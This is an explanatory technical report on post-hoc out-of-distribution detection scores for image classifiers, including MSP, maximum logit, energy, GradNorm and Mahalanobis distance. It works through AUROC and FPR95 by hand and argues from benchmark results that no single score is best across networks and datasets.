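# Why no single post-hoc out-of-distribution score is best across models and datasets

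## What a post-hoc score does and how a comparison is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution a machine-learning model was trained on. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. A post-hoc score is among the simplest tools for the task. It is a single number, computed from an already trained classifier, that a system uses to decide whether to accept the classifier's label or set the input aside. Researchers have proposed many such scores since 2016 and disagree about which is best.

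### The classifier, the score and the threshold

A score is needed because of what Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the closed-set assumption, that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. A network trained to separate cats from dogs will label a picture of an airplane as one or the other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may do so with high confidence if the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs. They trained a small network on automobiles and trucks, and its confidence on pictures of dogs was nearly indistinguishable from its confidence on trucks. The pictures were plainly of dogs, so mislabelled data cannot explain the result.

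To see where a score comes from, it helps to follow one image through the network. The early layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, the penultimate features. The last linear layer multiplies these features by a table of weights with one row per class (and usually adds a constant), which yields one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities p that sum to one:

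$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a toy network has three classes (cat, truck, airplane) and only two features, where a real one has hundreds or more. Its weights are (2, −1) for cat, (−1, 2) for truck and (−1, −1) for airplane, with no added constants. The results for three images might then be as follows.

| Image | Features | Logits (cat, truck, airplane) | Largest probability |
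|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 0) | 4, −2, −2 | 0.995 |
| Dog | (1.5, 0) | 3, −1.5, −1.5 | 0.978 |
| Mountain | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.450 |

The last column shows the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the oldest post-hoc score. To use a score to accept or reject images, someone has to set a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the system accepts every image that scores 0.9 or more and rejects the rest. It correctly accepts the cat and rejects the mountain, but it also accepts the dog and labels it a cat. A threshold of 0.98 would reject the dog, but it would also reject any real cat that scores 0.97.

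Li and colleagues observed this difficulty with dogs in a real network. They trained a ResNet-18, a small, standard image network, on these three classes and reached 95% accuracy. When they gave it images of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Since the logits are a function of the features, a score built on either has very little information for telling the dogs from the cats.

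Scores differ in which part of the network they use. Some use the largest logit or a smoothed version of it (the energy score). Others use the size of a gradient at the last layer or the distance between an input's features and those of the training images. Hybrid scores combine logits with features. In this report, a higher score means the input looks more like the training data. Several papers use the opposite sign convention, so their formulas can look reversed.

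### New classes and changed images

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the training distribution and out-of-distribution if it does not. An out-of-distribution picture can differ from the training pictures in two ways that matter here. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird, dog and truck, is the training set in much of this literature and serves as the example here.

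Under semantic shift, the input shows a class that was not among the training classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, an image of an apple or a mountain is a semantic shift, and none of the classifier's labels is correct. Under covariate shift, the input shows a training class but the image has changed in form, such as a blurred photograph or a cartoon of a dog. A correct label exists, and the classifier may well find it. Whether a detector should reject the blurred dog is a matter of choice. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts it as ID because a person would still call it a dog.

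Semantic shift also comes in degrees. Near-OOD inputs belong to new classes that resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs belong to classes that hardly resemble them. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues take their near-OOD images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show particular objects, such as bottles and apples. Their far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, surface textures and scenes. The distinction is harder to draw for ImageNet-1K, another training set in the same benchmark, which has a thousand varied classes. Zhang and colleagues could not sort new classes by meaning there, so they grouped the test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors.

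### Why the score is post-hoc

One could instead train a network to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, give the standard objection that there are infinitely many possible OOD inputs, so adding examples of them to the training set takes a lot of computation and can never cover them all. A post-hoc score needs no retraining, and it works on a model that someone else trained, provided the user can access the internal values the score requires. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) adds that the classifier keeps its accuracy on familiar inputs, because the score doesn't change the network. Most of the training-based methods that Zhang and colleagues tested lowered this accuracy slightly, usually by less than one percentage point.

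Besides being convenient, post-hoc scores applied to ordinarily trained networks gave the top results on ImageNet-1K in the same 2023 tests, although training-based methods did better on the small CIFAR datasets. Post-hoc scores vary in how much time and memory they need. MSP and the maximum logit add almost nothing to the time a network takes to classify an image. A nearest-neighbour score, which compares each input with stored features from the training set, took orders of magnitude longer and needs memory for those features.

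Post-hoc scores are also easier to compare, because twenty of them can run on the same frozen network. Any difference in their results must then come from the scores or their settings, not from a luckier training run. The comparison holds for that network but may not hold for another.

### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

Two measures are most often used to summarize thousands of scores as one number for comparison. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) reviewed current practice and found no paper that omitted the first, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of ID inputs correctly accepted against the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as the threshold moves. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly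 chosen OOD input, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%.

The second measure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. To compute it, one sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of ID inputs, then measures the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*). A lower FPR95 is better.

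Ten invented scores for a CIFAR-10 classifier are enough to compute both.

| ID image | Score | OOD image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0.99 | Wolf | 0.95 |
| Horse | 0.97 | Bottle | 0.70 |
| Truck | 0.93 | House number | 0.55 |
| Frog | 0.88 | Woven cloth | 0.48 |
| Cat | 0.62 | Mountain | 0.40 |

AUROC is the share of ID–OOD image pairs in which the ID image scores higher. Five ID images and five OOD images make 25 pairs. The ship and the horse each score higher than all five OOD images. The truck and the frog each score higher than four, all but the wolf, and the cat scores higher than three, all but the wolf and the bottle. The ID image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%.

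FPR95 is the fraction of OOD images accepted at the highest threshold that still accepts at least 95% of the ID images. With only five ID images, rejecting one would leave 80%, so the threshold must be the lowest ID score, the cat's 0.62. Two of the five OOD images, the wolf and the bottle, score at least 0.62, so FPR95 is 40%.

The same change affects the measures differently. If the cat had scored 0.45, it would have outscored only one OOD image, and AUROC would have fallen from 84% to 76%. The threshold would have dropped to 0.45, so the house number and the woven cloth would also have been accepted as ID, doubling FPR95 to 80%. AUROC is calculated from every pair, but FPR95 depends on the scores of the lowest-scoring ID images. In a small test, a handful of odd photographs of familiar things can change FPR95 a lot.

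FPR95 also depends on whether "positive" refers to the ID inputs or the OOD inputs, though AUROC does not. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers that use each convention and some that don't specify one. Liang and colleagues treat ID as positive, while Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive. With OOD as the positive class, the threshold must reject 95% of the OOD images, and FPR95 is the share of ID images rejected along with them. In the table above, rejecting all five OOD images means rejecting everything that scores 0.95 or less. This includes the truck, the frog and the cat, so FPR95 is 60%, compared with 40% under the first definition. Here, FPR95 always means the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted.

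### From one baseline to many rival claims

The comparison began with Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), who proposed MSP in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They used it to detect both inputs from another distribution and inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The second task has since become a separate field called failure detection. They warned against taking softmax probabilities at face value. The softmax exponential turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, so a network seldom spreads its probability evenly, even when the input is meaningless. When given random noise, a classifier of handwritten digits assigned an average probability of 91% to its chosen digit.

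Yet the ranking of the scores was informative even though their size was not. On the same noise, MSP reached an AUROC of 90% because real digits scored even higher. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against photographs of scenes, AUROC was 95%. MSP did much worse on some other tasks. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, AUROC for telling weblogs from newspaper text was only 61%, although the paper notes that the weblogs were unusually close to the training text. The paper offered MSP as a baseline in the hope that later work would beat it.

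The following year, Liang and colleagues introduced ODIN, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax and slightly changes each input image to raise its score. On a CIFAR-10 network tested against crops from Tiny ImageNet, it cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% and raised AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. Scores based on feature distances followed in 2018, the energy score in 2020, and ReAct, which caps unusually large features, in 2021. The papers introducing these methods typically reported improvements over earlier ones.

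These claims do not establish a consistent ranking. According to *VOLTA* (2026), a 2019 evaluation found that ODIN did best with ImageNet as the training set, while two other methods did best with Places, a collection of scenes. When Zhang and colleagues ran ODIN on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it scored below MSP, the baseline it had clearly beaten in earlier tests. ODIN's AUROC was 82.9% against 88.0% for MSP on near-OOD images, and 88.0% against 90.7% on far-OOD images. The earlier and later results may both be correct, because the tests differed. Liang and colleagues used other networks and other test images, and they chose ODIN's settings separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 held-out images from that dataset. Zhang and colleagues chose settings on images whose classes did not appear in the test.

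OpenOOD was built to remove some of this disorder by providing a single benchmark with fixed rules. Its developers had reviewed the test set-ups of more than a hundred recent papers and found no consistent pattern in the datasets. Even with the rules standardised, Zhang and colleagues concluded that no method led consistently across datasets. ASH, a method that deletes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest, had the highest AUROC of the post-hoc methods on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, at 78.2% near-OOD and 95.7% far-OOD, compared with 76.0% and 85.2% for MSP. On CIFAR-10, however, ASH trailed MSP by almost 13 points on near-OOD images.

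Those figures date from 2023, but the disagreement continues. Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 that simple scores such as MSP still tend to match the best results, even on the more sophisticated benchmarks. New scores still appear, such as *TriScore* (2026), which combines an energy score with two other signals. *SABRE* (2026) points out that much of this work assumes a detector's effectiveness on a benchmark is a stable property that will carry over to deployment. The results for ODIN and ASH give little support for that assumption. A score's rank has changed with the network, the test images and the settings, and it can also change with the measure used. A comparison therefore has to fix such conditions before "best score" means anything.

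## Maximum softmax probability, maximum logit and energy

MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score are all computed from the classifier's logits alone, and in their basic form none has a setting to tune. Even so, they can rank the same images differently.

### Three formulas and an identity

For a classifier with K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, write z_max for the largest logit. The scores are then

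$$\text{MSP} = \frac{e^{z_{\max}}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{maximum logit} = z_{\max}, \qquad \text{energy score} = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

where log is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of a fraction is the logarithm of the top minus the logarithm of the bottom, so

$$\log \text{MSP} = z_{\max} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j} = \text{maximum logit} - \text{energy score}$$

The logarithm of MSP is the difference between the maximum logit and the energy score. Taking a logarithm preserves order, so MSP ranks images by this difference. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) derived this identity and introduced the energy score for this task.

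*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) states that the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by more than zero and at most log K, where K is the number of classes. The excess is close to zero when one logit is much larger than the rest and reaches log K when all are equal. The energy score is therefore a smoothed maximum logit. It can rank two images in the opposite order from the maximum logit only if their largest logits differ by less than log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

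Adding the same constant c to every logit leaves MSP unchanged, because the top and bottom of its fraction are both multiplied by e^c, but it raises the maximum logit and the energy score by c. MSP therefore depends only on the differences between logits, while the other two scores also depend on their overall level. The maximum logit ignores all classes but the top one. The energy score includes every class, but a strong second class raises it, making the image look more familiar, whereas the same second class lowers MSP and makes the image look less familiar.

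### Three images in three orders

Suppose a three-class network gives these logits for images A, B and C.

| Image | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 9, 0) | 0.731 | 10 | 10.31 |
| B | (6, 0, 0) | 0.995 | 6 | 6.00 |
| C | (9.9, 9.8, 9.7) | 0.367 | 9.9 | 10.90 |

For image A, the exponentials of the logits are about 22,026, 8,103 and 1, and their sum is about 30,131. MSP is 22,026 divided by 30,131, or 0.731, and the energy score is the logarithm of 30,131, or 10.31. The identity holds, since log 0.731 and 10 − 10.31 both equal −0.31.

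MSP ranks the images B, A, C. It is high when one class clearly beats the rest, even if the winning logit is modest. The maximum logit ranks them A, C, B. It is high when there is strong evidence for some class, whether or not another class comes close. The energy score ranks them C, A, B because C's three large logits all raise the score, even though the classifier gives those three labels similar probabilities.

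Which order is right depends on what the images show. If A is a photograph of a husky, and the network has separate classes for huskies and malamutes, then a familiar image should produce two high logits, and MSP scores it too low. If C is a strange object that slightly resembles every class the network was trained on, then ranking it first, as the energy score does, is a mistake.

The maximum logit and the energy score depend on the overall level of the logits. Adding 5 to each of B's logits gives (11, 5, 5), which leaves the predicted class and all three probabilities unchanged but moves B from last place to first on both scores.

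### The original case for energy

Liu and colleagues argued in 2020 that MSP discards useful information. They gave a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number to a WideResNet, a wide residual network, trained on CIFAR-10. The MSPs were nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

The main experiment used the same kind of network and six OOD test sets of textures, house numbers and scenes. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, replacing MSP with the energy score cut average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on textures and house numbers. On textures, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8% while AUROC dropped from 88.5% to 85.2%. The energy score therefore accepted fewer OOD textures at the FPR95 threshold but separated them from in-distribution images less well across all thresholds.

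With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the energy score reduced average FPR95 from 80.4% with MSP to 73.6%. Most of that gain came from one test set of cropped scene photographs, where FPR95 fell from 66.5% to 35.3%. The average improvement over the other five sets was about two percentage points. The AUROC gains were more even, and the energy score beat MSP on all six sets.

Liu and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason to expect such gains. A natural way to detect OOD inputs is to estimate p(x), the probability density of the input x under the training distribution, and reject inputs with low density. Energy-based models, a family of models borrowed from statistical physics, define a density from any scoring function. With the sign used here, the definition reads

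$$p(x) = \frac{e^{S(x)}}{Z}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log p(x) = S(x) - \log Z$$

where S(x) is the energy score and Z is the total of e^{S(x)} over all possible inputs. Z is practically impossible to compute, but it is the same for every input, so it cannot affect the order. Ranking by the energy score is then the same as ranking by density. Substituting this into the identity gives log MSP = −log p(x) + z_max − log Z, in which the density appears with the wrong sign. On this account MSP works only because the maximum logit, which tends to be higher for familiar images, outweighs the error.

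### Testing the density argument

The argument assumes that the density defined by the classifier's logits resembles the density of the real images. One can write down the formula for any classifier, but ordinary training contains nothing that would make the two agree. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y:

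$$\text{loss} = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

If every logit for an image rises by c, the first term falls by c, the second rises by c, and the loss does not change. Because c can differ from image to image, two networks can have identical probabilities, accuracy and loss on every image while their energy scores rank those images in opposite orders. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) states this as a formal result and concludes that the energy score need not reflect the density.

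The loss leaves the logits' shared offset free, but in practice training largely fixes it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so its entries sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the last layer's weights across classes. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights, pulls that sum towards zero. The average logit then becomes nearly the same for every image, as in the toy network with cats, trucks and airplanes, whose logits always sum to zero. Its value is unrelated to how common an image is, and fixing it doesn't make the scores agree. For example, logits of (6, 5, −11) and (4, −2, −2) both sum to zero, but the first list has the higher maximum and the lower MSP.

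In its general form, the energy score divides the logits by a temperature T before taking exponentials, then multiplies the final logarithm by T. The score approaches the maximum logit as T approaches zero, and its ranking approaches a ranking by the average logit as T becomes very large. In 2020, Liu and colleagues raised T from 1 to 1,000 and found that detection got worse. This may be because the average logit is nearly constant and so carries little information about the image.

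More direct evidence comes from JEM, a model trained to classify images and estimate their density at the same time. If density were the reason the energy score works, JEM's density estimate should be an excellent detector. But in a comparison by Liu and colleagues, the density estimate of a JEM trained on CIFAR-10 did worse than its softmax score. The density estimate reached an AUROC of 67% against both house numbers and CIFAR-100, while the softmax score reached 89% and 87%. An ordinary classifier's energy score reached 91% and 87% on the same tests.

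A NeurIPS reviewer of *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) raised this discrepancy, noting that the energy score and JEM's log-density differ only by a constant and asking why one should do so much better than the other. The reviewer later accepted the reply and raised the paper's rating. Another reviewer suggested that the argument needs self-normalised outputs, meaning logits whose common level training has already fixed.

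Even a well-fitted density might not be enough to detect OOD images. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which generative models, which learn to produce images like those in the training set, assigned high likelihood to OOD images. The 2020 results are good evidence that the energy score beat MSP on those networks and test sets, especially by FPR95, but weak evidence that it did so by measuring density.

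Later work has tried to remove unwanted offsets. For classifiers of graph data, where the inputs may be the nodes of a network, *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes NODE-SAFE, which limits how much the sum and size of the logits can vary between nodes. It does this during training, so it is not purely post-hoc. *TriScore* corrects an offset that belongs to a class instead of an image. Some classes get larger logits than others on all familiar images, so *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit, estimated on ID data, before computing the energy.

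In 2021, Guarrera and colleagues found the same unevenness in the CIFAR networks that Liu and colleagues used. The typical maximum logit differed so much between predicted classes that a single threshold rejected familiar images of some classes far more often than those of others. They proposed a separate threshold for each class. Neither correction removes an offset specific to one image.

### Maximum logit when classes are similar

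The argument for the maximum logit is more practical. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, observed that CIFAR-10's classes are fairly distinct, whereas many of ImageNet-1K's look alike. A network shown a familiar dog may divide its probability among several breeds. MSP is then low because the exact breed is hard to determine, even though the image is familiar. Image A in the example above is such a case. Its largest logit stays at 10 however many other classes have similar logits.

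They trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K and another on Places365, a dataset of scenes in 365 classes, and tested both on noise, computer-generated blobs, textures and photographs of scenes. They used none of the OOD images for tuning. Average AUROC rose from 85.2% with MSP to 87.2% with the maximum logit on ImageNet-1K, and from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365. On CIFAR-10 the two scores were almost equal, at 90.1% and 90.2%, which would explain why the difference had not shown up in earlier work on small datasets.

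About half of the ten-point average gain on Places365 came from the artificial blobs, for which AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs from 69 scene classes the network had not seen, the test closest to practical use, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%.

In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also tested KL matching. They computed the average probability distribution for each predicted class, then scored a new image by how closely its own distribution matched one of these templates. A dog image whose probability is spread over the usual similar breeds would match well. AUROC was 88.7% on ImageNet-1K, slightly above the maximum logit, and 85.8% on Places365, the same as the maximum logit. KL matching uses only softmax probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits. These results are consistent with the diagnosis that MSP scores confusion between similar classes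 as unfamiliarity, but they show that fixing this doesn't require raw logits. The maximum logit is still simpler and requires no templates.

The maximum logit had a clearer advantage on two other tasks. One was multi-label classification, in which a photograph may correctly have several labels, such as a person and a bicycle, and the network predicts each label separately. A softmax makes the label probabilities sum to one, so a second correct label lowers MSP. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 90.3%, while MSP, computed by applying a softmax to the same outputs, was 19.6 points lower. Using the average of all logits instead of the largest gave an AUROC of 55.5%, not far above chance.

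The other task was anomaly segmentation, in which the detector scores every pixel of a street scene. MSP tends to fall along the outlines of ordinary objects, where one class meets another. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the maximum logit can stay level across these borders even as the highest-scoring class changes. Using the maximum logit instead of MSP raised AUROC from 87.7% to 89.3% on simulated streets and from 87.7% to 92.6% on real ones.

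### Which logits help on which network

Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* that the three scores treat the logits below the largest differently. The energy score adds their contribution, MSP subtracts it and the maximum logit leaves it out. Which of these helps depends on whether the lower logits tend to be higher for familiar or unfamiliar images, and that varies between networks.

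They tested networks trained on ImageNet-1K against six OOD datasets. The table gives average FPR95, then average AUROC, in percent, for three of them.

| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8 / 75.7 | 80.3 / 74.8 | 86.1 / 73.9 |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0 / 77.6 | 66.4 / 83.2 | 64.3 / 83.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 54.2 / 83.7 | 47.9 / 83.6 | 48.7 / 82.2 |

Each score has the lowest FPR95 on one network. MSP has the highest AUROC on ResNet-50d and, very narrowly, on Swin. Averaged over all six networks in the study, the maximum logit has the lowest FPR95, at 54.5%, against 56.4% for energy and 58.3% for MSP. MSP has the highest average AUROC, at 82.1%, followed by the maximum logit at 81.9% and energy at 80.7%. The maximum logit's 2019 advantage over MSP on ImageNet-1K therefore appears again in average FPR95 but not in average AUROC.

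Shijo and colleagues then sorted each image's thousand logits from largest to smallest and looked at them one rank at a time. On ResNet-50d, the second-largest logit had mostly the same distribution for ImageNet-1K images as for iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs used as OOD data. The logits ranked 190th, 350th and 900th separated the two groups about as well as the largest did. On Eva, a large transformer, the 190th and 900th were useful for separating them, but the 350th was not.

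Adaptive Top-k Logits Integration (ATLI) picks the useful ranks for each network. Real OOD images are not available at that stage, so it creates substitutes by averaging pairs of training images and by sampling unusual feature vectors. It then selects the 100 ranks that best separate training images from these substitutes and gives each rank a plus or minus sign according to which group has the higher average. After rescaling each rank to a common mean and spread, it adds the signed average of the selected logits to the maximum logit to get the final score.

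ATLI reached an average FPR95 of 47.8% and an AUROC of 86.9%, compared with 54.5% and 81.9% for the maximum logit. Using ranks 10 to 80 for every network, instead of choosing ranks separately for each, kept much of this gain, with 50.2% and 86.8%. However, Shijo and colleagues chose that range from plots that included test data, so these results may be optimistic. On MobileNetV3 the fixed range had a better FPR95 than the ranks chosen for that network, 60.8% against 65.4%, so artificial OOD images are evidently an imperfect guide to which logits will help on real ones.

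LogitGap, also from 2025, takes a simpler route. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it as the largest logit minus the average of the logits ranked second to N-th:

$$\text{LogitGap} = z'_1 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N} z'_j$$

where z′ is the list of logits sorted from largest to smallest. Like MSP, LogitGap stays the same when every logit rises by a constant. Unlike MSP, it has no upper limit, so very confident images do not crowd together near one. With N = 3, the example images score 5.5 for A, 6 for B and 0.15 for C. That is MSP's order, but A and B are now close. The lowest-ranked logits mostly add noise, so the standard version sets N to 20% of the number of classes. Another version chooses N using at most 100 ID images and synthetic OOD data.

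The paper includes a theorem that LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than that of MSP when MSP uses a temperature above 2(K − 1). With a thousand classes, this means dividing the logits by more than 1,998, whereas ordinary MSP divides them by one. At very high temperatures, MSP's ranking approaches that of the largest logit minus the average logit, which is LogitGap with N = K. The theorem therefore compares LogitGap with a nearly equivalent score, and any advantage over ordinary MSP has to be shown by experiments.

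The main experiments used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing each image with the class names, and the similarities serve as logits. With ImageNet-1K classes, average AUROC on three difficult OOD sets was 79.2% for LogitGap, 77.2% for MSP, 77.0% for the maximum logit and 74.8% for energy. FPR95 was high for all four methods, from 75.2% for LogitGap to 81.6% for energy.

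Liang, Hou and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, which allows a rough comparison with the 2020 energy results. AUROC was nearly equal across the scores, at 89.8% for MSP, 89.9% for the maximum logit, 90.0% for energy and 90.6% for LogitGap. FPR95 was 37.2% for MSP and 48.3% for energy, an 11-point lead for MSP, whereas energy had led by 18 points in 2020. The two studies used different networks and test images, and may also have defined FPR95 differently. The paper describes FPR95 as the share of OOD images accepted but follows the OpenOOD protocol, which uses the opposite convention. AUROC is the same under either convention, and energy's was higher than MSP's by one point or less in both studies.

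## Gradient-norm, feature-based and hybrid scores

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K turns each image into 2,048 penultimate features and then into 1,000 logits. Two images with different features can therefore have identical logits, and a score computed only from the logits cannot distinguish them. Gradient-norm, feature-based and hybrid scores also use the features. Each depends on some pattern in the features, such as their size or the shape of their distribution, but ordinary training does not guarantee that pattern.

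### GradNorm as a product of two factors

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) proposed GradNorm. This score uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution and the softmax output, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. GradNorm is the size of the divergence's gradient with respect to the last layer's weights. Familiar images should score higher because the classifier's output for them is usually far from uniform.

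With K classes, logits z and probabilities p, the divergence is

$$D = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \log p_j - \log K = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j z_j - \log K$$

Its derivative with respect to the logit z_j is p_j − 1/K. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features h, so raising the weight that connects feature i to class j by a small amount raises z_j by h_i times that amount. The derivative with respect to that weight is therefore h_i(p_j − 1/K). The L1 norm of a list of numbers is the sum of their absolute values. Applied to all these derivatives, it splits into a product:

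$$\text{GradNorm} = \sum_{i,j} |h_i|\,\left|p_j - \tfrac{1}{K}\right| = \left(\sum_i |h_i|\right)\left(\sum_j \left|p_j - \tfrac{1}{K}\right|\right)$$

The first factor is the L1 norm of the features, and the second is the L1 distance between the softmax output and the uniform distribution.

Suppose that in the earlier three-class example, image A's features have an L1 norm of 10 and image B's have an L1 norm of 5.

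| Image | Softmax output | Distance from uniform | Feature norm | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.731, 0.269, 0.000) | 0.795 | 10 | 7.95 |
| B | (0.995, 0.0025, 0.0025) | 1.323 | 5 | 6.62 |

The distance for A is |0.731 − 0.333| + |0.269 − 0.333| + |0.000 − 0.333|, or 0.795. MSP ranks B above A, but GradNorm ranks A above B because A's features are twice as large. Image C, which the energy score ranked first, has a nearly uniform output. Its distance is only 0.07, so it would need a feature norm of almost 100 to match B's GradNorm score.

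The second factor also differs from MSP when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, an output with all its probability on one class is 1.998 from uniform, and an output split evenly between five dog breeds is 1.990 from uniform. MSP is 1 for the first output and 0.2 for the second. GradNorm therefore barely penalises confusion between a few similar classes. The main complaint against MSP on ImageNet-1K was that it penalises such confusion too much.

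Huang and colleagues tested each factor separately on a 101-layer residual network trained on ImageNet-1K, with four OOD sets covering plants and animals, scenes, and textures. The average AUROC was 74.7% for the feature norm alone, 81.7% for the distance from uniform alone, and 86.3% for their product. So on this network, the norm carried information that the probabilities lacked.

GradNorm works only if familiar images tend to have larger features. This is plausible in an ordinary classifier because training rewards a large logit for the correct class, and large features are one way to produce it. But many transformers apply layer normalisation near the end of the network, which rescales each image's features to a common spread and removes much of the difference in size. The feature norm can also become less useful in networks without layer normalisation. When Huang and colleagues tripled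 the width of their 101-layer network, GradNorm's average AUROC fell from 84.6% to 78.9%.

### Whether the gradient adds anything

Because the product is exact, you can compute last-layer GradNorm from the features and probabilities without calculating a gradient. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) replaced the distance from uniform with other functions of the output. On the same ImageNet benchmark, the feature norm times the energy score reached an average AUROC of 87.9%, against 86.4% for GradNorm, and did better on all four OOD sets. A variant with a different norm reached 91.7%, but they chose that norm using the test images and acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

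Multiplying by the feature norm sometimes made detection worse. Igoe and colleagues also ran six small tests among handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, using each dataset in turn as the training set. GradNorm averaged 90.6% in these tests, while its second factor alone, without the feature norm, averaged 93.5%.

Igoe and colleagues also proposed a second gradient score, ExGrad, which averages the gradient's size over the labels the network considers likely. It too is a product of the feature norm and a second factor, but here the second factor measures uncertainty, so it tends to be smaller for familiar images, while the feature norm tends to be larger. ExGrad averaged 92.5% on the small tests and 69.4% on ImageNet. They could not explain the drop, but a likely cause is that the two factors change in opposite directions.

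Gradients from earlier layers might still contain information that the last layer's features and probabilities do not. One hypothesis is that the gradient measures how much the feature-extracting layers would have to change to fit an unfamiliar image, and that this change would be large. That is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' own results, in which GradNorm had an AUROC of 81.1% when computed over all the network's parameters and 86.3% when computed over the last layer alone.

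Igoe and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly with a score that also included training images from every class. A network can make its output uniform for one image without learning anything general, but fitting this larger set is harder. If gradients measured how much the feature extraction had to change, the full network's gradient should have done better here than the last layer's. It averaged 78.7%, compared with 92.5% for the last layer. GradNorm's success therefore doesn't show that deeper gradients help, although another method might benefit from them.

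### Mahalanobis distance

The best-known distance-based score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They first average the training features of each class c to get a class mean μ_c. They then subtract from each training image the mean of its class and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from the differences, which records how much the features vary within classes and which ones vary together. The score of a new image is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean:

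$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have within-class variances of 4 and 0.25. An image 2 units from its class mean along the first feature scores −2²/4 = −1. An image only 1 unit away along the second scores −1²/0.25 = −4, so it counts as less familiar although it is closer in ordinary distance.

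The score assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and that all classes share one covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this by a connection with the softmax. Under the assumption, the logarithm of class c's density at h is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the class probabilities. The other two terms form a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form of a logit. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier. The distance also includes the cancelled term, which the logits lack and which depends on how far the features are from the origin, regardless of class.

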